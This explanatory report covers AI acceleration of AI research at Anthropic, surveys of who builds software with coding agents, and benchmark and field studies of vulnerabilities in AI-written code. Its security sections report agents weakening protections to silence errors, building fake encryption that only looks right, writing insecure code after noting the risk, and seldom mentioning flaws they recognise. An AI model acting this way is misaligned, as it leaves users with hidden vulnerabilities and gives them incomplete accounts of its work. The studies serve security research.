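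A company can speed up without AI by buying more chips or hiring more people. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic was moving at 1.9 times its old pace and AI caused 80% of the increase, it would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. With the lowest estimate, 1.1 times, AI would have added less than a tenth of the old pace.

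Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence from companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material, but it says much of that material had several plausible interpretations.

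The redactions matter most for predicting whether the acceleration will continue. According to the weak-link argument, faster coding should soon be held back by another limit, such as the supply of chips for experiments or the judgment needed to choose which experiments to run. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz says Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

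The exact figure matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met it. METR's central estimate of 1.9 is just below two, and its wide confidence interval is consistent with either view.

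## Surveys and usage data on who builds software

Repository records mostly cover people who could already program, so to find out who else builds software, researchers have to survey people or study AI companies' usage data. In both kinds of evidence, "building" can mean making a prototype to show an idea, a product that others rely on, or a private tool for one person, such as a librarian's program for sorting a personal reading list, which affects nobody else if it breaks.

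### Professional programmers

JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) found that 68% of professional developers used coding agents every day and 90% used one at work at least once a week. JetBrains, which sells programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 developers worldwide between May and July 2026. Its definition of a professional includes data scientists and testers who write code, but about 90% of the sample were programmers or software engineers. JetBrains weighted the answers by region, employment, programming language and familiarity with its own products. These weights don't directly account for interest in new tools, and developers who like such tools may be more willing to answer questions about them.

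Daily use could mean one small request or a whole day's work. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), the same developers estimated that, on average, agents wrote 47% of their code and that they themselves wrote 38% with some AI assistance and 27% by hand. These figures add up to 112% because developers chose from ranges such as 21–40%, and JetBrains used the midpoints. Scaled to a total of 100%, the agents' share is about 42%. About 22% of developers said that agents wrote more than 80% of their code.

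JetBrains asked about code written for work, which can range from a throwaway script to a product with millions of users. Many professionals also limit what agents may do. In *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey by the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, 60% of respondents blocked agents from changing systems without approval.

### People in other technical work

METR surveyed 349 technical workers, only 87 of whom were software engineers, between February and April 2026. The rest included 129 academics and PhD students, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The gains in value may be smaller than the gains in speed because people also use AI for jobs they would otherwise have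 skipped.

METR has several reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Developers in its first trial thought they were working faster when they were slower. Its own staff, who know about that trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and is confident that both exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, so people with strong views on AI may be overrepresented. METR still considers averages this high plausible. But the averages cover any work that respondents or their teams would value, including papers and analysis, so they don't measure how much software anyone built.

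### People outside software jobs

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives more direct evidence from about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model read each transcript and inferred the person's occupation in about 70% of sessions. Software jobs were the largest group, followed by business and finance, then arts and media, management, and science.

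People in software jobs had verified success in 34% of sessions that produced code, compared with 29% for everyone else. Success counted as verified if the model judged that the person had achieved their aim and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests or the person's confirmation. The rates of at least partial success were almost equal, at 89% and 88%.

The small gap is surprising, but it doesn't show that programming skill no longer matters. These people had chosen a tool designed for programmers, and some scientists and accountants can program. They may also have attempted easier tasks. A session counts as producing code if it changes even one line, so the figures mix tiny corrections with complete applications. Anthropic cannot see whether anyone used the code afterwards.

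Most people who use AI do not use coding agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that, among people active on ChatGPT or Codex in the four weeks to 11 June 2026, fewer than 1% of those with personal accounts had used Codex, compared with 17.3% of those with organisational accounts. Codex use was growing fastest among "non-developers", but the paper classifies people by what they usually ask for, so a lawyer who mostly builds apps counts as a developer. Growth among non-developers is therefore largely growth in work other than software. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that about 20% of more than five million weekly users, or roughly a million people, are knowledge workers, and that they mainly make things like reports and spreadsheets.

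National surveys also suggest that few workers write code with AI. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), about 55% of American workers had used AI for at least one of 11 tasks at work. CBS News reports that 12% used it for customer support and that a smaller share, which includes professional programmers, used it to write code.

### People with no programming training

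App-building services attract people who would probably never use a programmer's tools. In Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* (2026), 80% of the people building on its platform described their role as non-technical. Their projects include websites, online shops and inventory systems, which together receive 720 million visits a month. However, some people in non-technical roles, such as founders or designers, may know how to program.

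The Next Web's *Lovable hit $500 million in revenue with 146 employees* reports more than 50 million projects. That averages about 14 monthly visits per project, though a few popular sites could account for most of them. Eight in ten people in Lovable's survey hoped to earn money from their projects. Some have earned five- or six-figure sums, but Lovable did not disclose how many. The Next Web also warns that nobody has independently audited the figures and that a survey of active users favours enthusiasts.

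*From Prompting to Verification* sorts vibe coders by training instead of job, with 54 people in each group. The table shows the percentage of each group who had built each kind of software.

| Kind of software | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small scripts or automation | 51.9 | 64.8 | 70.4 |
| Creative or hobby projects | 59.3 | 50.0 | 51.9 |
| Web or mobile apps | 31.5 | 31.5 | 37.0 |
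| Prototypes or demos | 9.3 | 24.1 | 27.8 |
| Production software for work | 16.7 | 14.8 | 33.3 |

Non-developers mostly made hobby projects and small scripts, which are often private tools. Only nine of the 54 had made production software, the category closest to a product others rely on. But non-developers agreed more strongly than professionals that vibe coding let them build software they could not have built otherwise.

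The groups are less distinct than their names suggest. Fewer than half of the non-developers said they never coded in any other way. Of 96 participants asked about their experience twice, about four weeks apart, 26% put themselves in a different group the second time. There is therefore even less evidence about people who have never programmed than the table indicates.

*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes how a non-programmer built an app to help her and her colleagues manage school trips. She made it as the culmination of an online course on Google's AI tools. She wrote a specification, had the AI build the app, tested it and got the errors corrected, all in Romanian. The AI made significant mistakes, but she ended up with a working app without expert help. She had prepared well and knew the problem from her own work.

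### Small organisations without developers

Small organisations are the hardest group to count. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI in any part of their work from December 2025 to May 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a supplement to the same survey, reports a figure of 18% of firms, which rises to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees because large firms use AI more. A shop that drafts its advertisements with a chatbot counts as an AI user, so these figures set only a rough upper limit on the share of firms that build software with AI.

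*One in three small firms build software to fix gaps* (Salivio, 2026) reports on research by Emergent, an app-building service that interviewed 300 business operators and examined more than 50,000 live applications. One in three small business owners on Emergent's platform had built software to solve a problem that no existing product addressed. This figure covers only firms that had already joined an app-building service, although the headline suggests it covers all small firms. The count of live applications excludes prototypes that were never put online, but it may include applications with no regular users.

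### Differences by country, experience and income

East Asian developers now report the heaviest use of agents. JetBrains found that 32% to 35% of developers in China, Japan and South Korea had agents write more than 80% of their code, compared with about 16% in Europe and the UK. The 2025 preprint of *Who is using AI to code?* estimated that at the end of 2024, AI wrote 11.7% of Chinese developers' new Python functions, compared with 21.6% in India, 24.3% in Germany and about 30% in the United States. China may have caught up quickly, but the preprint measured public code on GitHub, while JetBrains asked about code for work. Many Chinese programmers also use a different site, Gitee, which the preprint did not cover.

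The relationship between experience and AI use also seems to have reversed. In 2024, AI wrote 41% of the code from Americans who had just joined GitHub and 28% of the code from those who had been there longest. By mid-2026, senior developers were more likely than juniors to leave most of their coding to agents. The two studies again measured different things, but a reversal would make sense if autocomplete mainly helps people who struggle to write code, while agents mainly help people who can specify what code should do and judge the result.

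There is much less evidence on income. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) compares Claude conversations, excluding Claude Code, by the usual pay for that kind of work. Conversations about work typical of the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens (the small units of text a model processes) as those for the lowest-paid third, partly because better-paid work more often involves demanding outputs, such as apps. These figures are based on the typical pay for a task, not the user's income, so they can't show whether richer people build more software or gain more from it.

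### Can anyone build software now?

Many people without programming training can now make a tool that works for them, and some have made products that others use. These studies don't show that anyone can do this, because the people in them had all chosen to try, and those who failed early may have left before anyone counted them. In All About Cookies' *Vibe Coding Statistics*, a survey of 1,000 American adults run with the app builder Base44, 59% had an idea for an app, tool or website, but very few had ever built one.

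Researchers have partly measured how much not knowing what to ask for holds people back. Anthropic had a model rate how well each person understood the task, rather than how well they could program. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can specify exactly which rules a script must apply to the accounts. People rated as novices had a verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for those rated intermediate or higher. Anthropic compared sessions with similar kinds of work and similar estimated value. But the rating depends partly on whether the person corrects Claude or Claude corrects them, so a session that goes badly could make its user look less expert. *Good Vibrations?* (2025), which draws on interviews and online posts, also finds that newcomers to software have particular trouble expressing what they want, but it does not measure how often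 this stops them.

Noticing and fixing errors is also harder for beginners. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code in 19% of cases, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. In *From Prompting to Verification*, all three groups had similar opinions of the quality of AI-written code, so non-developers were aware of its faults, but they were more likely to give up on debugging because they could not understand the code. About 45% of professionals always checked code before using it, and non-developers were the only group in which some people never did. People who did more coding without AI checked more often. After the researchers adjusted for this and other differences in use, group no longer predicted how often people checked, which suggests that practice may matter more than job title.

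*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* cites a 2025 study in which one person pasted 31 error messages in a row into the AI instead of investigating the cause. Users of newer agents may need to do this less often. The share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% over the seven months of Anthropic's data, though those data include professionals.

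Hosting means keeping a program running on a computer that its users can reach. Operating software, which includes putting it online and configuring it, grew from 14% to 21% of Claude Code sessions. This suggests that agents are doing more of this work, but it doesn't show how often people without training succeed at it. The evidence on cost is also indirect. In Anthropic's data, work conversations about building apps used more than three times as many tokens as the median work conversation, but tokens measure computing, and the price to the user depends on their subscription. None of these studies measures how many people abandon a project because they can't afford to continue.

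The claim that non-programmers will be unable to maintain their apps is based mostly on argument rather than data. The Next Web points out that maintaining and debugging an app over years has historically required engineers, and that Lovable's figures do not show whether its users can do this without them. An app for school trips may work well until the school changes its payment system or the one person who understands the app leaves. Better agents might handle such changes, but few of these apps are old enough to show whether they can. Lovable's usage data begin only in January 2025.

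## Laboratory tests of the security of AI-written code

Someone who builds an app without reading its code can see whether it works, but not whether a stranger can get at its data. Researchers began testing the security of AI-written code in 2021, soon after GitHub Copilot appeared. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Hammond Pearce and colleagues gave Copilot 89 unfinished programs, each stopping where careless code would create a known type of weakness. About 40% of the 1,689 completed programs were vulnerable. The researchers deliberately chose risky situations, so this figure doesn't describe everyday code. They also didn't ask programmers to complete the same programs for comparison.

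Two trials in 2022 compared people who had an AI assistant with people who did not, and their results differed. Neil Perry and colleagues at Stanford gave 47 people short security-related tasks, such as encrypting a message. Those with an assistant wrote less secure code on most tasks and were more likely to believe that it was secure. Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students write a shopping-list program in C, and those with an assistant made serious security mistakes at a rate at most 10% higher than those without. The choice of tasks may explain the difference. Weak encryption appears to work as well as strong encryption, so a person who accepts it gets no warning, whereas memory errors in C often crash the program during testing.

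Both trials were small and used early models that could not run code. Most later studies use no human participants and test only the code that models and agents write, so they can cover far more tasks. They have found that AI-written code often works but is vulnerable, and that how often it is vulnerable depends heavily on the type of flaw and on the code already in the project.

### Testing code with exploits

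Mark Vero and colleagues at ETH Zurich built one of the main tests, *BaxBench* (2025). In each task, a model writes the backend of a web application, the part that runs on a server and handles the data. The 392 tasks cover 28 scenarios, each in 14 programming frameworks.

A test program first sends the finished application ordinary requests and checks the replies. For the library's loans page, it would log in as one member and request that member's loans. It then runs prepared exploits for the types of weakness (CWEs) likely to arise in the task. Here it would stay logged in as the first member and request another member's loans. If the page displays them, the page has the vulnerability.

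An application that does nothing is secure, so researchers count code as secure only if it also works. They report the share of tasks for which the code works and the share for which it both works and withstands every exploit tried. If these are 80% and 60%, a quarter of the working applications are vulnerable.

An application that withstands the exploits may still be vulnerable to attacks that nobody tested. For *AutoBaxBuilder*, von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write new tests and exploits for the BaxBench scenarios, then ran these on the same applications as the experts' originals. The new exploits marked more than twice as many applications as insecure. But among 2,227 working applications, they missed 164 that the experts' exploits had caught, mostly because they did not check whether the application stored passwords as plain text. Either set alone would have made the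 code look safer than it was, and a third set might find more flaws.

Badly written exploits can also give false alarms. The researchers inspected all 71 new exploits by hand and found one unsound. They left out tests that overload the server because these often penalised applications for limits that the task did not specify.

### Scanning code for known patterns

Scanning the code without running it takes less work. A scanner compares the code with many patterns that often indicate a flaw, such as a database command that includes text a user typed. The same patterns can be used on thousands of programs, whereas each new task needs its own exploits. But a scanner may raise a false alarm by flagging the database command even if an earlier line has made the text safe. It could also easily miss the fault in the loans page, because the fault is a missing check, and only someone who knows the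 library's rules can tell that the page needs it.

In *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (2026), Flood, of the security consultancy IOActive, used 72 automatic detectors to score code that 27 models and tools wrote for 730 requests. The small open model StarCoder2 came fourth, ahead of GPT-5.4, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored below GPT-3.5 Turbo. The score covers only security, so a weak model might do well by writing less code for the detectors to flag, though the ranking could also mean that newer models are no safer. Models scored higher as agents than by themselves. GPT-5.4 rose from 59.5% to 78.7% in the Codex app, and Opus 4.6 rose from 55.9% to 63.4% in Claude Code.

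Veracode, which sells security testing, also scans AI-written code. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* puts the average security pass rate at 56% across more than 100 models, which Veracode describes as barely changed from an earlier 55%. GPT-5.5 did best of the 11 new models, at 68%, while six scored between 50% and 53%. Nearly all the code compiled, but that doesn't show that it worked correctly.

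The type of flaw made far more difference than the model. *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* (Underhill, 2026) gives average pass rates of 87% for avoiding weak encryption and 83% for SQL injection, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a database command. The rate was 15% for cross-site scripting, in which the text runs as code in another visitor's browser, and 12% for log injection, in which it adds false entries to a program's records. If the four types counted equally, the average would be 49%, and leaving out log injection would raise it to 62%. The headline figure therefore depends heavily on which flaws Veracode chose. The trend over time is more informative if the tasks stay the same, but Veracode published the report in July, before Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came out.

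### Code that works but is vulnerable

In exploit tests, AI models write working code much more often than secure code. Von Arx and colleagues used their system to create 40 new scenarios, called AutoBaxBench, for less than $4 each. The best model they tested, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, wrote working code in 83% of the tasks and code that was both working and secure in 36%. Its scores on the original BaxBench were 81% and 60%.

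In the ten hardest scenarios, 83% of the model's code worked but only 25% was also secure. These scenarios averaged 3.5 possible types of flaw each, and a single flaw is enough to fail. A model that avoided each type 71% of the time would avoid all of them only about 30% of the time, which matches the secure share of the working code. The number of possible flaws can't fully explain the result, though, because the ten easiest scenarios had fewer than half as many and the model still scored only 36% on them.

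Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, tested agents on existing projects instead. Each of the 186 tasks in their benchmark, SusVibes, starts with a vulnerability that the developers of a public Python project later fixed. The researchers go back to the vulnerable version, delete the whole affected feature and ask an agent to write it again from a description that doesn't mention the flaw. Tests based on the developers' own then check whether the feature works and whether the flaw has returned. The projects average 236,000 lines of code.

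The best agent, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote working code in 57% of the tasks, but the code was both working and secure in only 11.8% of them, so 79% of its working code was vulnerable. In one task it wrote a password check that gave the right answers but took measurably different times, which could reveal to an attacker which usernames exist. Ordinary use of the website would never expose this flaw.

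Zhao and colleagues conclude that a vibe coder who accepts whatever passes the functional tests will leave a vulnerability around 80% of the time, but this applies only to tasks like those in their benchmark, SusVibes. In every SusVibes task, a human programmer wrote vulnerable code the first time, so people would score zero by design. Researchers can therefore use the benchmark to compare agents, but not to show that agents write less secure code than people do.

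Extra warnings helped only a little. When the agent first had to pick the likely weaknesses from a list, the share of secure solutions rose to 14.5%, but the share of working solutions fell to 50%. When the researchers told it the exact type of weakness to avoid, 15.1% of solutions were secure and 55.4% worked. A gain of three percentage points is only about six tasks, so it could be due to chance.

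### How agents copy existing flaws

A project's existing code also affects what an agent writes. Sun and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave agents the same task in versions of a repository that differed only in whether the existing code was secure.

Their first experiment used 96 tasks, made from 24 AutoBaxBench scenarios in four frameworks each. An agent had to write a new application in a repository that was either empty or held up to five finished applications. The existing applications did unrelated jobs and the agent did not need to read them, but they could contain some of the same types of flaw. The researchers tested GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Compared with an empty repository, the share of new applications that worked and were secure was 3.4 percentage points lower on average when the existing applications were insecure, and 4.4 points higher when they were secure.

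The second experiment used real C and C++ code from five projects, including the video software FFmpeg. Each had once contained memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or write outside the memory set aside for its data. The researchers removed the code surrounding 20 of these flaws and asked agents to fill the gaps. The agents could use similar code elsewhere in the project as a model. Most of that code included the necessary safety check in one version of each task and lacked it in the other. The agent's code passed if the project built and an input known to trigger the old flaw no longer did.

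All five models in this experiment, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, did worse when the similar code was insecure, by an average of 35.4 points. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 91% of its attempts when the similar code was secure and 42% when it was insecure.

The 3.4-point figure compares insecure neighbouring code with none, while the 35.4-point figure compares it with secure neighbouring code. The first experiment's equivalent of 35.4 is 7.8 points, the difference between secure and insecure neighbours. The remaining difference makes sense, since an agent that fills a gap in a program has to read the code around it. The researchers also used a small set of C and C++ tasks, keeping only flaws with similar code elsewhere in the project, so 35.4 points shows how strong the effect can be, not how much it lowers the security of a typical change.

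Agents seem to copy particular patterns rather than become less secure in general. When the neighbours' flaws were of types that could not occur in the new application, the results changed little and in no consistent direction.

Instructions changed how much the agents copied. Developers often ask an agent to match a project's existing style, and this made the problem worse. For GLM 5.3, the loss from insecure neighbours doubled from 4.5 points to 9. In the C and C++ tasks, the same instruction widened the gap for every model, to between 39 and 55 points. Warning agents not to bring in bugs from existing code, or reminding them about security in general, narrowed it to between 11 and 32 points. In the first experiment, however, the warning also reduced the benefit of secure neighbours compared with the instruction to match their style. The warning seems to make agents rely less on all existing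 code.

The agents could often recognise their own mistakes when asked. The researchers took vulnerable C and C++ code written by three of the models and asked each model whether the code it had just written contained any bugs. On average, the models identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked instead why they had written the code that way, the models cited similar, equally vulnerable code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of their answers. Models can be wrong about their own reasons, but these answers agree with the experiment. Unless asked, the agents rarely mentioned the flaw. Opus 5.5 warned of it in 11.8% of its final messages about vulnerable code and Opus 5 in 5.9%, while the other three models never did.

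Sun and colleagues worry about a cycle in which each copied flaw becomes a model for the next. Their experiments cover only one step of this cycle, so they don't show that projects decline in this way. The same mechanism could also help a project, because fixing an old flaw replaces a bad example with a good one.

### Do newer models write safer code?

Endor Labs, which sells tools for securing code, tests new agents on an extended version of SusVibes. It tells them to follow good security practice and doesn't count solutions that they appear to have copied or remembered from the published fix. The table combines scores from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) and *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026). The last two columns are calculated from the others.

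| Agent and model | Works (%) | Works and is secure (%) | Works but is vulnerable (%) | Vulnerable share of working code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4 | 45.3 | 6.1 | 39.2 | 87 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 78.2 | 10.6 | 67.6 | 86 |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 73.7 | 32.4 | 41.3 | 56 |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | 87.2 | 37.4 | 49.8 | 57 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.1 | 21.8 | 41.3 | 65 |
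| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6 | 20.1 | 47.5 | 70 |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1 | 34.1 | 48.0 | 58 |

On this test, the newest models write safer code. From Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.6, Claude Code got much better at writing working code while the vulnerable share hardly changed, but that share fell sharply with Opus 5. Small differences in the table mean little, because each agent tried each of about 200 tasks only once, which leaves a margin of error of up to seven points either way. Endor Labs has also revised its scores, raising GPT-5.4's secure share from the 17.3% reported in *Is AI Coding Safe?* (2026) to 21.8%.

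A bigger problem is that models may remember the public fixes for these old flaws. Compagna excluded solutions that Opus 5 seemed to remember, which lowered its score from 46.4% to 32.4%. Compagna found no such solutions from GPT-6 Astra, so at least one large improvement doesn't appear to come from memory.

A newer model can write less secure code than its predecessor. Zhao and colleagues compared four models on only the tasks that all of them had solved, so that no model was penalized for attempting harder ones. On these tasks, 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's working code was secure, compared with 21.4% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

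As the fourth column of the table shows, Sonnet 4 produced working but vulnerable code in 39% of the tasks and Fable 5.1 did so in 50%, even though a smaller share of Fable 5.1's working code was vulnerable. Sonnet 4's code failed to work more often, and a developer would probably have thrown the broken code away. A model that writes working code more often can therefore leave more vulnerabilities across the same tasks.

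Rising output has a similar effect. Suppose a team publishes 100 features a year that handle sensitive data, and its old agent leaves a vulnerability in 30 of them. A new agent reduces that rate by a third, roughly the drop from Sonnet 4 to Fable 5.1. Output might rise by 30%, the gain Demirer and colleagues estimated for releases, or by 180%, their estimate for commits.

| Situation | Features a year | Vulnerable share | Vulnerable features |
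|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| New agent, output up 30% | 130 | 20% | 26 |
| New agent, output up 180% | 280 | 20% | 56 |

The break-even point is 150 features. If the team publishes more than that, it publishes more vulnerable features than before, even though each feature is less likely to be vulnerable.

The team could also have the agent review every feature before publication. Sun and colleagues' agents recognised about 70% of the vulnerabilities in their own code. If the team's reviews found the same share and the team fixed all of those, the number of vulnerable features would fall from 56 to 17. This estimate is optimistic, because the agents in that experiment reviewed only code that the researchers already knew was vulnerable. The experiment also doesn't show how many false alarms the reviews would raise about the other 224 features.

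## The security of AI-written code in public projects and live applications

In laboratory tests, researchers assess code as soon as an agent finishes it. In a public project, a maintainer may still reject the code, ask for changes or remove it later, so researchers have also tracked what agents submit and what happens to it. Several use AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The subset they use most contains 33,596 agent pull requests to 2,807 popular GitHub projects, up to the end of July 2025.

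### How agents' security work fares in review

*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that 1,293 of these pull requests, about 4%, concerned security. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) counted 675, or 2%. Both teams began with a keyword search, but they defined security differently. Rabbi and colleagues searched mainly for the names of flaws and attacks, such as "injection", and then used an AI model to discard about a third of the 1,047 matches. Siddiq and colleagues checked their matches by hand and also counted changes such as login rules, safer settings and compliance with standards. In this broader sample, agents mostly did supporting work, such as tests, documentation and better error handling, rather than fixing vulnerabilities.

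A pull request meant to improve security can still add a flaw. Rabbi and colleagues ran the Semgrep scanner on projects before and after 675 such pull requests by AI agents, and it raised new warnings for 104 of them, or 15.4%. About 36% of the 853 warnings concerned inefficient text-matching rules, which an attacker could use to slow a program down badly. Another 13% concerned command injection, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a command to the operating system, and 10% concerned path traversal, in which a request reaches files outside the intended folder. The warnings are not confirmed vulnerabilities, and the researchers did not scan people's work for comparison, so people could have a higher or lower rate.

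Maintainers merged 52% of the 675 pull requests, closed 32% without merging them and had not yet decided on the rest. Siddiq and colleagues found that maintainers merged agents' security-related pull requests less often than their others and took longer to review them. Complexity and wordiness predicted rejection better than security topics did, so these differences may not reflect extra care. Rabbi and colleagues found that maintainers often rejected pull requests because of inactivity or missing tests, so a rejection is weak evidence that a reviewer found a flaw. They also found that maintainers merged many flawed pull requests, which makes a merge weak evidence that the code has no flaws.

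Many pull requests from AI agents get no discussion. In *The Quiet Contributions*, Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran (2026) studied 4,762 such pull requests to Python projects, all merged or closed without comment. In 98.5% of them, the number of vulnerabilities Semgrep found did not change. Merged and rejected pull requests had similar effects on this number, so the scan results could not explain the maintainers' decisions.

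This result is less reassuring than it seems. The count is net, so an agent that removes one flaw and adds another appears to have changed nothing. Semgrep also tends not to detect when a check is missing, as in the library's loans page. Codex wrote 96% of these pull requests, so they provide little evidence about the other agents. Some changes, such as documentation edits, were very unlikely to affect the count.

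### Five agents compared with human developers

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared the same 33,596 agent pull requests with 4,027 by people. The human pull requests came from the same months and from 810 projects that had also received agent pull requests. Kraishan searched the added lines of 8,933 pull requests in three programming languages for patterns that suggest eight types of weakness. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. Agents left passwords or similar secrets in the code less often than people did (0.9% against 2.2%).

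The share of pull requests with a suspicious pattern was 1.6% for Cursor, 2.5% for Codex and 9.5% for Claude Code. The Claude Code figure comes from only about 23 pull requests, and Claude Code's pull requests were much longer than the other agents', so there were more lines in which the search could find a suspicious pattern.

Kraishan then followed the merged pull requests for 90 days to see how often maintainers reverted (undid) them. The merged percentages in the table are calculated from Kraishan's counts.

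| Author | Pull requests | Merged (%) | Median lines changed | Reverted within 90 days (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 83 | 63 | 6.1 |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54 | 61 | 14.5 |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43 | 76 | 12.5 |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65 | 96 | 11.4 |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59 | 495 | 10.5 |
| People | 4,027 | 76 | 52 | 11.5 |

Only Codex and Devin differ significantly from people. Kraishan identified reverts by the wording of later commits to the file the pull request changed most. This method misses code that someone rewrote without saying so, and it may count reverts of other changes to the same file.

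The agents' code did not appear to need more small repairs than people's either. None of the five agents' pull requests were followed by more later commits per changed line than people's were. For Claude Code the median was 0.5 later commits per 100 changed lines, against 5.3 for people, but much of this gap may come from the length of its pull requests. One later commit counts as 2 per 100 lines after a 50-line change and 0.2 after a 500-line change. Without the adjustment for length, Claude Code was only negligibly below people. Later commits may also add features rather than fix code.

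The agent and human pull requests are less closely matched than the study's design suggests. The revert figures cover 23,248 agent pull requests, but only 9,750 agent pull requests in the whole study came from the 810 projects that supplied the human ones. At least 58% of the agent pull requests in the revert comparison therefore come from other projects, which may revert changes more or less readily. Developers also choose which tasks to give an agent. If they gave Codex small, well-defined tasks, that would partly explain its low revert rate.

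### Applications built almost entirely by AI

Popular projects have maintainers, but a vibe-coded application may go online without anyone reviewing it. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, found vibe-coded applications through traces that Claude Code and Lovable leave in public repositories. They started with 74,800 repositories and kept 38,078 that looked like real, documented applications. In 9,041 of these, AI had made the first commit and written at least 90% of the commits and lines. The researchers called these vibe-coded, although the records cannot show whether a person read the code. Almost all were web applications. Of those, 984 were online, and the researchers chose 200 of them at random.

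Two coding agents audited each application twice, with different security instructions, and produced 11,150 reports. The researchers removed duplicates and flaws that AI had not introduced, which left 2,125 candidates. Another agent checked whether an attacker could reach each flaw and tried to confirm it with a harmless test on the live site. Two of the researchers then reviewed the remaining 1,287 by hand and kept the 1,186 that both considered exploitable. To check whether the agents had missed anything, two outside researchers independently audited 20 of the applications and found no new flaws.

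Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability, and those 182 had a median of six vulnerabilities each. The researchers rated 66% of the vulnerabilities high or critical. The most common type, found in 64% of the applications, was broken access control, which includes faults like the one in the library's loans page. One healthcare provider's site exposed a large amount of customer information.

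The researchers also read the code, its history and its comments to work out how each flaw arose. In 55% of cases, the agent had broken a security rule that the user never mentioned, such as the rule that the server must check permissions. Another 15% came from designs that only had to look right in a demonstration, such as fake encryption. In 9%, the agent had added a protection in one place but not in others that needed it, and in 8% it had weakened a protection to make an error go away. Unfinished code accounted for 4%. In one application, users could log in without a password check, and the code included a note to add the check later.

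To see what might prevent such flaws, the researchers recreated the situations behind 70 of them and had an agent do the work again. Given a short request in a non-expert's words, the agent reproduced the flaw in 26% of attempts. Adding that the code should be ready for production lowered the rate to 11%, and a set of security instructions had almost the same effect. A detailed technical request raised the rate to 46%, apparently because the agent followed it too literally. A weaker model reproduced the flaw more often than the standard one, in 40% of attempts, but a stronger model did no better than the standard one. In about a fifth of the attempts that reproduced a flaw, the agent had noted the risk and written the insecure code anyway, so asking an agent whether its code is safe is not enough unless something also makes it act on the answer.

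The 91% figure has no equivalent for websites built by people. Deng and colleagues give industry figures for the same types of flaw but warn against a direct comparison because the methods differ so much. Four AI audits of 200 small websites built by people might also find something wrong with most of them.

### Tracing published vulnerabilities to AI

Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar* describes a tracker that starts with vulnerabilities that are already public. For each one, the tracker finds the commit that fixed it and traces the repaired lines to the commit that introduced them. If that earlier commit carries an AI tool's signature, such as a line naming Claude as co-author, an AI model checks whether the commit really caused the flaw.

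Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* lists 78 AI-linked CVEs from May 2025 to 24 March 2026, 43 of them high or critical. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, the monthly number rose from six in January to at least 35 in March. The rise could reflect more AI-written code, more signatures that identify it, or more flaws per line.

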